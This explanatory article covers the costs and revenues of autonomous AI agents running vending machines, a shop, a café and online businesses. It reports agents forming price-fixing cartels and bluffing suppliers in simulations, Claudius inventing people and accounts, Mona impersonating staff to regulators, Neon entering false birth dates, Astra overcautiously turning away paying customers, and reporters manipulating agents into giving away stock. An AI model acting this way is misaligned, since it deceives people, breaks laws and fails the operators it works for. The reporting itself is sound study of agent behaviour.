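# How autonomous AI agents earn money and get the resources to keep running

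## What an agent must earn to keep running

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction. An agent with the goal of selling a product may write a web page, send emails, read the replies and change the price, and may continue for weeks, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The person or organisation that sets an agent running is its operator, and the agent's accounts and bills are in the operator's name.

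Some operators have tried to make their agents cover those bills by having them run shops, start online businesses, bid for freelance jobs, trade with money they were given or ask audiences for donations. People have also traded cryptocurrencies linked to a few agents because of their fame. Whether an agent covers its costs depends as much on how much it spends as on how much it earns. If the money runs out, the company that supplies the model stops answering requests and the hosting company switches off the server.

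### What the bills consist of

Few operators own machines that can run a leading model. Most send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which charges by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of a word (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) lists prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and $4 and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, a job in which an agent reads two million tokens and writes twenty thousand would cost about 42 cents on Luna and $8.40 on Opus, before any discounts.

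An agent can easily read two million tokens, because the model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, the agent's software resends the whole history: the instructions, the earlier actions and whatever the tools returned. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the software sends 100,000 tokens at the fiftieth step and about 2.5 million over all fifty. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed (caching), which reduces the cost of resending the history but does not eliminate it.

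*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens eight models used to repair 500 real software problems, with four runs at each problem. The agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as a model uses when it chats or reasons about code, and input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. On average, the most expensive run at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34 between reruns of an identical task, and no rewording of the task narrowed it. It also shows that the range of likely costs can be predicted at little expense. An operator can therefore budget for a month of jobs with more confidence than for any single job.

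Agents are poor at predicting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues asked models to forecast it before starting a task, the forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. An agent that quotes a customer a fixed price before it begins could therefore charge too little and lose money.

The provider charges for tokens even when the agent fails the job. In the same experiment, models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. They also found that in the expensive runs, models tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

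The agent's remaining bills are like those of any small online firm. Its software runs on a server, a rented computer that stays on. It also has to pay for many of its tools, such as web search, an email service and a database of sales leads. The payment processor keeps a share of what each customer pays.

### The break-even condition

Computer scientists who study "self-sovereign" agents, meaning agents that would pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, put these bills into one inequality. Over any given period the agent needs

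*expected revenue ≥ model use + servers + tools + payment fees + failed attempts*

Expected revenue is the average of the possible revenues, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 contract counts as $500. Model use is the token bill for work that succeeds. Servers, tools and payment fees are the three bills just described. The last term is what the agent spends on work that fails. If every attempt costs the same and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, and the failed attempts add (1 − *p*)/*p* times the cost of the successful one. Failures therefore add 20% to the cost of each success if one attempt in six fails, and 100% if half fail.

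An agent whose average income covers its costs can still run out of money before it gets paid. The agent with a one-in-ten chance at $5,000 and monthly bills of $400 satisfies the inequality, but nine times in ten it ends its first month with no money to pay them. It needs a reserve, which only the operator can supply at the start. An agent doesn't have to earn money around the clock, however. If it runs only when it has a paying job, it can meet the condition in a narrow line of work that would never support it full time.

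The more serious problem is that the inequality leaves out several costs, so a business can satisfy it and still lose money every month. It has no term for goods, although a shop has to buy stock before it can sell any. It also omits advertising, which a newcomer with no reputation will probably need, and human labour, although most agents depend on a person to some extent.

### A worked example

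In a hypothetical business with invented numbers, an agent sells a downloadable product for $39. Its model costs $1 an hour to run, about what the developer MiniMax reported for its M2.5 model in 2026. The agent runs continuously, so the model costs $720 for a 720-hour month. Failed attempts add a fifth of that, or $144. The server costs $30 and the tools $50. These costs total $944 a month, even if the agent sells nothing.

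A payment processor takes 3% of each sale, or $1.17, which leaves $37.83. The business therefore needs 25 sales a month to cover its $944 in costs, which looks achievable.

It assumes that 25 buyers turn up without advertising. Suppose instead that every buyer comes from an advertisement, each click costs $1, and 2% of the people who click go on to buy. The agent then spends $50 on 50 clicks to get one sale, which brings in $37.83, so it loses $12.17 on each sale before paying for any tokens. More sales increase the monthly loss, from $1,248.25 at 25 sales to $2,161 at 100.

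Whether the business can work depends on the share of visitors who buy. Above roughly 2.6%, each sale brings in more than its advertising cost, so additional sales help cover the fixed bills. At 4%, advertising costs $25 a sale, which leaves $12.83 towards those bills, and the agent needs 74 sales a month to cover them. A modestly more persuasive web page can therefore give a hopeless business a chance of breaking even, though doing so would still be difficult.

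### Three measures of profit

When someone announces that an agent made a profit, the word can refer to at least three different sums.

*Cash profit* is the agent's income minus what it spent from its own balance, including any goods and advertising it paid for. It excludes the costs of compute and human labour. Money the operator put into the balance at the start is not income.

*Profit after compute* is cash profit minus compute cost, which is the cost of running the model and the machines the agent uses. Operators often pay this cost from a separate account, so it is easy to leave out.

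*Full profit* is profit after compute minus the cost of the human work that the business needed.

In the invented business, the agent pays for its tools and the payment fees, and the operator pays $894 for the model, the failed attempts and the server. The operator also spends ten hours a month on accounts, complaints and repairs, at $30 an hour. The example assumes that buyers arrive without advertising.

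| Sales in the month | Cash profit | Profit after compute | Full profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $706.60 | −$187.40 | −$487.40 |
| 30 | $1,084.90 | $190.90 | −$109.10 |
| 40 | $1,463.20 | $569.20 | $269.20 |

With 20 sales, the agent's own balance grows by more than $700, and its operator could post a genuine screenshot of that gain. But the business still loses money on the other two measures. It needs 33 sales to cover all its costs.

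Only full profit shows whether an agent is self-sustaining, meaning that its income covers its full running cost over a stated period without gifts from its operator. It is also the least reliable of the three figures, because operators rarely log their hours and many would say they worked for fun. Those hours should still be counted as a cost at a reasonable wage, because an agent that needs ten free hours a month from an enthusiast stops when the enthusiast loses interest. Compute is also hard to price when the operator is an AI company that pays less than the list price for its own model. The list price is fairer, because anyone else copying the business would have to pay it.

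### Why cheaper compute may not mean smaller bills

Compute is the only cost on the list that has been falling very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter after two years.

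For the invented business, a 13-fold fall would cut the monthly cost of the model and the failed attempts from $864 to about $66. The fixed bills would drop to $146, which four sales would cover. An agent that does the same work for several years, always using the cheapest model for the job, could in principle save this much.

List prices are less encouraging. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of hundreds of models from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for capability. The adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, but not at all in the last seven months. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the decline came entirely from newer models doing more for similar money. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what an agent business pays for. This is weak evidence against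 the Epoch figure, because Zhu had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models behind that figure and says the data cannot test it. Epoch's figure is also for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole range on offer.

An agent's operator may be tempted to buy the best model available, because a stronger model may haggle better or make fewer costly mistakes, and competitors will be using it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold as they grew larger and reasoned at greater length.

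People disagree about whether agents are getting more expensive relative to the workers they might replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated hourly rates from a chart by METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) an agent can manage. He puts the best rates at between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The rate rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that it failed half the time, though Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

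METR's records of individual runs show lower costs than Ord's method implies. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10, because it takes the money needed for much longer tasks and divides it by a shorter time. In METR's records, successful runs near each model's limit cost around 3% of the human wage, with no upward trend. These records are probably the better guide to the typical bill, since they give what each task used. Ord's figures are closer to what an operator must be ready to risk on a hard job. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

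Companies' spending suggests that when tokens get cheaper, companies mostly use more of them. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that compute costs his team far more than its employees do. A research team at a company that makes AI chips is not a typical customer. But by July 2026, O'Brien reported that ordinary workplaces had begun to look for cheaper AI, after their costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. In the invented business, if the price of tokens fell 13-fold and the agent used 13 times as many, its tokens would still cost $864 a month.

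Even an operator who keeps the whole saving has to find customers. If paid clicks cost $1 each and 2% of visitors buy, advertising costs $50 per sale, and the agent loses $12.17 on every sale even if the model is free.

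## Running shops, vending machines and a café

A vending machine doesn't need to buy online ads, because its customers already walk past it. An agent can use email and software to choose the stock, find suppliers, set prices and keep enough cash for the next order. Most experiments of this kind come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company. Its main business is testing models for the leading AI developers before release, according to *What happens when AI runs a store* in the newsletter Sources. The company started with a simulated vending machine, moved on to real ones in offices, and in 2026 opened a shop and a café.

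### A simulated year with one machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine on a San Francisco street for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. If it fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends in bankruptcy. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

The agent first searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. Once it has ordered, the goods go to a storage room, and the simulation adds them to the agent's inventory. The agent then uses a software tool to move them into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash. Running this cycle for a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

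Andon Labs added several difficulties to the benchmark that it had met with real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and honest suppliers also expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers may demand costly refunds at any time. None of these problems is hard to solve once, but it is hard to keep solving them over many millions of tokens. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary page by the research group Epoch AI, describes the benchmark as a test of this kind of reliability.

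When Andon Labs began building the first version in late 2024, models struggled to string several actions together. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

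As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515 over five runs. The table below shows results for it and three other models. The last column gives the price per million output tokens at which a run that used 100 million output tokens would cost as much as the model gained.

| Model | Final balance | Gain on the $500 | Output price that would use up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
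| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $15,015 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $10,682 | $107 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $9,119 | $91 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $7,024 | $70 |

GPT-6 Astra's gain averages about $41 a day. With only five runs per model, the order below first place is uncertain. Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way, and the older Opus 4.7 is only $245 behind it. The long-term trend is clearer, with the best score rising by about $822 a month in nearly a straight line. Andon Labs found that the top models use their tools as steadily at the end of the year as at the start, and that they get good prices by bargaining persistently with suppliers or finding better ones.

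The score corresponds to cash profit before the cost of running the model. A model averages 60 to 100 million output tokens in a run. CodingFleet, a site that compares models for programmers, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so its output would cost $1,800 to $3,000. If the software sends 50,000 tokens of history with each of 4,000 requests, the input adds 200 million tokens, or $1,000 without caching. GPT-5.5 would then keep roughly $3,000 to $4,200 of its gain. This is a loose estimate. Andon Labs' token figure implies at least 10,000 output tokens per message, most of which would have to be reasoning. If the figure includes some input, the bill is smaller.

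Profit after all costs would be lower still, because the tool that moves drinks from storage to the machine is free. Paying a person $25 an hour to do that job for two hours a week would cost $2,600 a year and leave GPT-5.5 with between $400 and $1,600. GPT-6 Astra would keep at least $8,400 if it used as many tokens as GPT-5.5 at the same price. The best agents could therefore support themselves by running such a machine if real customers behaved like the simulated ones.

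### Competition and price-fixing

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. This setup leads to price wars, and agents have repeatedly tried to escape them by agreeing on prices. In one round that Futurism described, Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

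In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation covering one year and emailed one another under pseudonyms, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol then undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

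Some models collude more than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports a round between two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5.

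An operator could not safely earn money this way, because price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and the European Union, and the company behind the agent would be held responsible. The main leaderboard uses solo runs, so cartels do not inflate its scores. Bluffing might inflate them, since Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price.

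### Project Vend: a fridge in an office

Anthropic tried the same business with real customers in spring 2025. It put a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in its San Francisco office, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the company's messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, but the agent wasn't told this.

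Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at almost everything to do with pricing. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular in the office, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

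Customers on Slack also talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails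 to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after noticing the date and deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not establish the cause.

The shop made a cash loss even without counting the cost of tokens. The instructions provided for an hourly fee to Andon Labs, so the loss may already include some of the human labour, but it would not include the time employees spent correcting the agent. Counting the tokens would make the loss larger, and counting the employees' time would increase it further.

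### The return to profit

Over the following months, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser let the agent compare suppliers. The agent could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. It still could not buy anything without checking with a person. Anthropic's follow-up report from December, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared. By then, the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

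One change was to add a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set sales targets for Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which reduce revenue as discounts do. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In one business update, Cash set a target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

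Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. The chief executive and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other. A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other company merchandise, many of which sold at a decent profit, and it left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

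One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to look up a new product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. Its quotes became higher and its promised waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also credits better prompts and the new research tools, though it did not test the changes one at a time. Employees had also begun to tire of pestering the agent for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

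Anthropic reports a trading profit, which is close to cash profit, and gives no figure for the cost of the tokens. If the shop had met Cash's target at the 50% margin Cash demanded, it would have had about $2,500 a month left to pay for the model, the restocking and the repairs. People did much of that work. Andon Labs stocked the San Francisco machines and bought a laser to engrave the metal cubes, while volunteers looked after the fridges in the other offices. Staff also had to keep the agents out of illegal agreements. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Full profit was almost certainly negative if people's work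 is counted at any normal hourly rate.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company handed control of the agent to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It lost hundreds of dollars.

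Journalists who set out to break a machine are more persistent than most office workers, but a few customers like them are enough to make a shop lose money. If an agent sells $10 items at a 50% margin, each item it gives away wipes out the profit from one full-price sale, and one persuasive employee can teach the whole office how to get free items.

The office machines seem to have done well when nobody tried to sabotage them. Andon Labs had seven in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), and charged the agents a fee when they asked for help with ordering or restocking. By the end of that year, the best models could run a machine at a profit, technews reports. In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubted whether humans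 could do much better. Petersson has a commercial interest in that claim, and neither source says whether the profit accounts for the cost of tokens. An office machine is also about as easy as retail gets, because the same customers pass every day and the host company provides the space.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved from a fridge to a shop. Its founders signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, a busy San Francisco neighbourhood, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff, who greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. Luna predicted a profit within three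 months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

The founders were right. When a reporter from SFGate visited in September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens. The shop sold board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks, and on a sunny weekday afternoon it had no other customers. The reporter had to order a can of Olipop soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was at the counter. Luna, apparently mishearing, replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. On another day, two people came in during the first hour of a clerk's shift, and neither bought anything.

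The shop's cash fell by $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last until the following spring. Part of the $40,000 went on opening stock, some of which is still on the shelves, so the cash loss from trading is smaller. Profit after compute is easier to judge. If sales do not cover the cost of tokens, the shop would lose money even if its goods, premises and staff were free.

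After all costs, the shop's profit is probably far lower than the balance on its screens suggests. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months. Rent in Cow Hollow, stock and tokens would bring the total well past $40,000, and sales were too small to make up the difference, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the wages or rent from another account.

The staff have also done some of the managing. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as keeping a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility over time off.

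Luna's handling of another employee directly cost the shop sales. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had written a staff handbook with rules for such cases, but the handbook was no longer in its memory, and Luna took no action for months. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed the worker in August, after people at Andon Labs reminded it that the handbook existed. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

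### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

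Mona was poor at daily ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

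By May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, according to PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that more than $16,000 had been used up. If the sales revenue went into the same account, Mona had spent more than $21,000. Much of this went on one-time setup costs, so the total is weak evidence of whether the café could survive once it was running.

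In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of a starting budget of 300,000 (about $28,000), which was larger than the budget reported in May. The balance had fallen by another 715 kronor before lunch on the day a reporter visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). At 715 kronor a day, the money would have run out in less than a month. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has probably added more money.

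By June, Andon Labs had also moved Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5. A barista found that the agent now checked stock down to the last box. It also asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns, though Mona had not stocked any that day and most of the menu was unavailable. It had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and had arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, but the driver had no key. A stronger model can also cost more, and CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at two and a half times the price per token of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

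In November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Two weeks after opening, it was attracting an estimated 50 to 80 people a day, according to *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026). Sales in those two weeks came to about $4,659, which is $333 a day, or $4 to $7 a customer. At that rate, ten customers would bring in at most about $70. On the days when tokens used up all the takings, nothing was left to pay for coffee, so profit after compute was negative. Full profit also has to cover rent and a barista, whose wages for a full day would alone exceed $70.

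### Why simulated profit has not carried over

In the simulation, customers arrive according to a formula, and an agent with sensible stock and prices will sell to them. The real businesses in Cow Hollow and Stockholm have no guaranteed supply of customers. People came to the café while an AI manager was a novelty, but most of them evidently did not become regulars.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each sale at a café brings in $6 and uses $2 of ingredients. The barista costs $150 a day, the rent $100 and the tokens $60. The café then needs 78 sales a day to break even, or 63 if the tokens are free. An agent that never misplaced an order would reduce waste, but the café would lose $270 a day if it made only ten sales. Better and cheaper models would lower the token bill, but the café would still need more customers to cover wages and rent.

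Andon Labs attributes the losses at the shop and the café to rent and wages, according to technews. In the simulation, the site costs $730 a year and nobody draws a wage. Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents do better when the operation is simpler, and that "There's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that no software interface lets an agent make the coffee itself. A person has to do each physical task, and the business has to pay that person whether or not customers come.

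Lost orders have a more technical cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when the history of a business outgrows that limit, the software has to leave out the older parts. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona made repeat purchases because old orders fell outside the window, leaving the agent with no record of them. The simulation adds every delivery to the inventory automatically, but in a café the agent has to rely on what people tell it and on its own notes, which can be wrong. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave an Andon Labs agent called Vendo dozens of requests at once in 2026, it recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the event.

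Manipulation looks easier to solve. Simulated customers can demand refunds, but they do not spend weeks looking for arguments that work. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led its agents to treat customers as a friend would. Vendo resisted manipulation better than Claudius had. The Fortune journalists tried to get it to buy firearms and marijuana, and one of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper to make a request look official. Vendo refused every request. However, refusing to buy forbidden goods is easier than judging whether a regular customer should get a 10% discount.

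Andon Labs expects the shop and the café to become profitable eventually, and says that each better model has run them noticeably better. The vending machines went from loss to profit within a year. But the changes that made them profitable improved the agent's decisions about prices and stock, in offices that already had customers and charged little or nothing for space. No one has run a comparable shop nearby under a human manager, so it is hard to say how much of the losses in San Francisco and Stockholm is the agents' fault. New cafés often lose money under human managers too. Luna also didn't choose its biggest cost, the rent, because the founders signed the three-year lease before handing over the business. An agent free to choose its own business could avoid rent and shop staff by selling online.

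## Starting an online business from nothing

An agent that sells online can choose a product made of text, pictures or code, produce it in minutes and send it to the buyer as a file. But a website has no foot traffic, so the agent has to attract every customer itself.

### The steps to a first sale

A new online business has to choose something to sell, build the product and a website, set up a way to take payment, find buyers and deliver what they order. If any of these steps fails, the business earns nothing.

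Building is the part of starting an online business that agents do fastest. *I gave 7 AI agents $100 each to build a startup* describes the first day of a 12-week race between seven coding agents, each of which had to pick its own business idea. By the end of that day, all seven had a live website. Gemini had written 104 blog posts. Kimi had built two different startups because it put files in the wrong directory and forgot its earlier work. Only one agent had spent any money, $10 on a web address.

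An agent can quickly choose something to sell, but choosing well is harder because chatbots now give away much of what a model can produce. The agent needs a product that people would rather buy than ask a chatbot for. Once a person has opened an account with a payment processor such as Stripe, the agent can create its own checkout page to take payments.

Most agents get stuck trying to find buyers. *Case File #0781* records a team of agents that built and launched products over 781 work cycles, tried at least 13 ways of reaching customers, and ended with no users or revenue. Social networks required phone numbers and checked for signs of automation, spam filters caught the team's emails, and sites that announce new products required a human to do the launch.

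Even when an agent can reach potential customers, a single mistake, such as quoting the wrong price, can lose the sale. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*. Most leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Rox sells AI tools for sales teams, so it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short.

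### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most complete test of all these steps is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, published on 5 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

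Andon Labs gave every business a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account, web hosting, a browser and email. This completed part of the payment step for the agents, who did not have to open a bank account or persuade a payment processor to accept them. The agents could also start more agents to share the work.

The rules banned human help and cold outreach (unsolicited messages to strangers). The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. These rules protected the public, but they prevented the agents from using the cheapest way to approach customers and from selling any product that takes longer than a day to make.

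| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $3,568, or $297 per sale. The average sale brought in $69. The losses exclude token costs, which Andon Labs did not publish, so the full losses were larger.

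Fable made its best sales to people with an urgent and specific need. Two orders for same-day funeral programmes brought in $338, and four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, brought in $316. Its other five sales, four at a Santa business and one at a translation service, came to $44. But the funeral business also had the largest loss of all 15 businesses, spending about $841 to win its two orders.

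All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's sites led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total, so each click cost at most about $2.60. If 4% of the same visitors had bought at the same average price, Fable would have made 26 sales and cut its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, not counting tokens and any extra delivery costs.

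Fable therefore got people to its websites, but too few of them bought anything. Some of that gap probably isn't due to AI. The 4% figure presumably includes established businesses with reviews and returning customers, and a person's three-day-old website would probably fall short of it too.

Neon needed the least help, completing tasks that the other two models passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Despite needing less help, Neon found only one customer, and it spent more per business than Astra.

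### Why selling nothing came first

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, so Astra came first without making a sale. Andon Labs says Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. According to Faisal, it would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were ready to pay.

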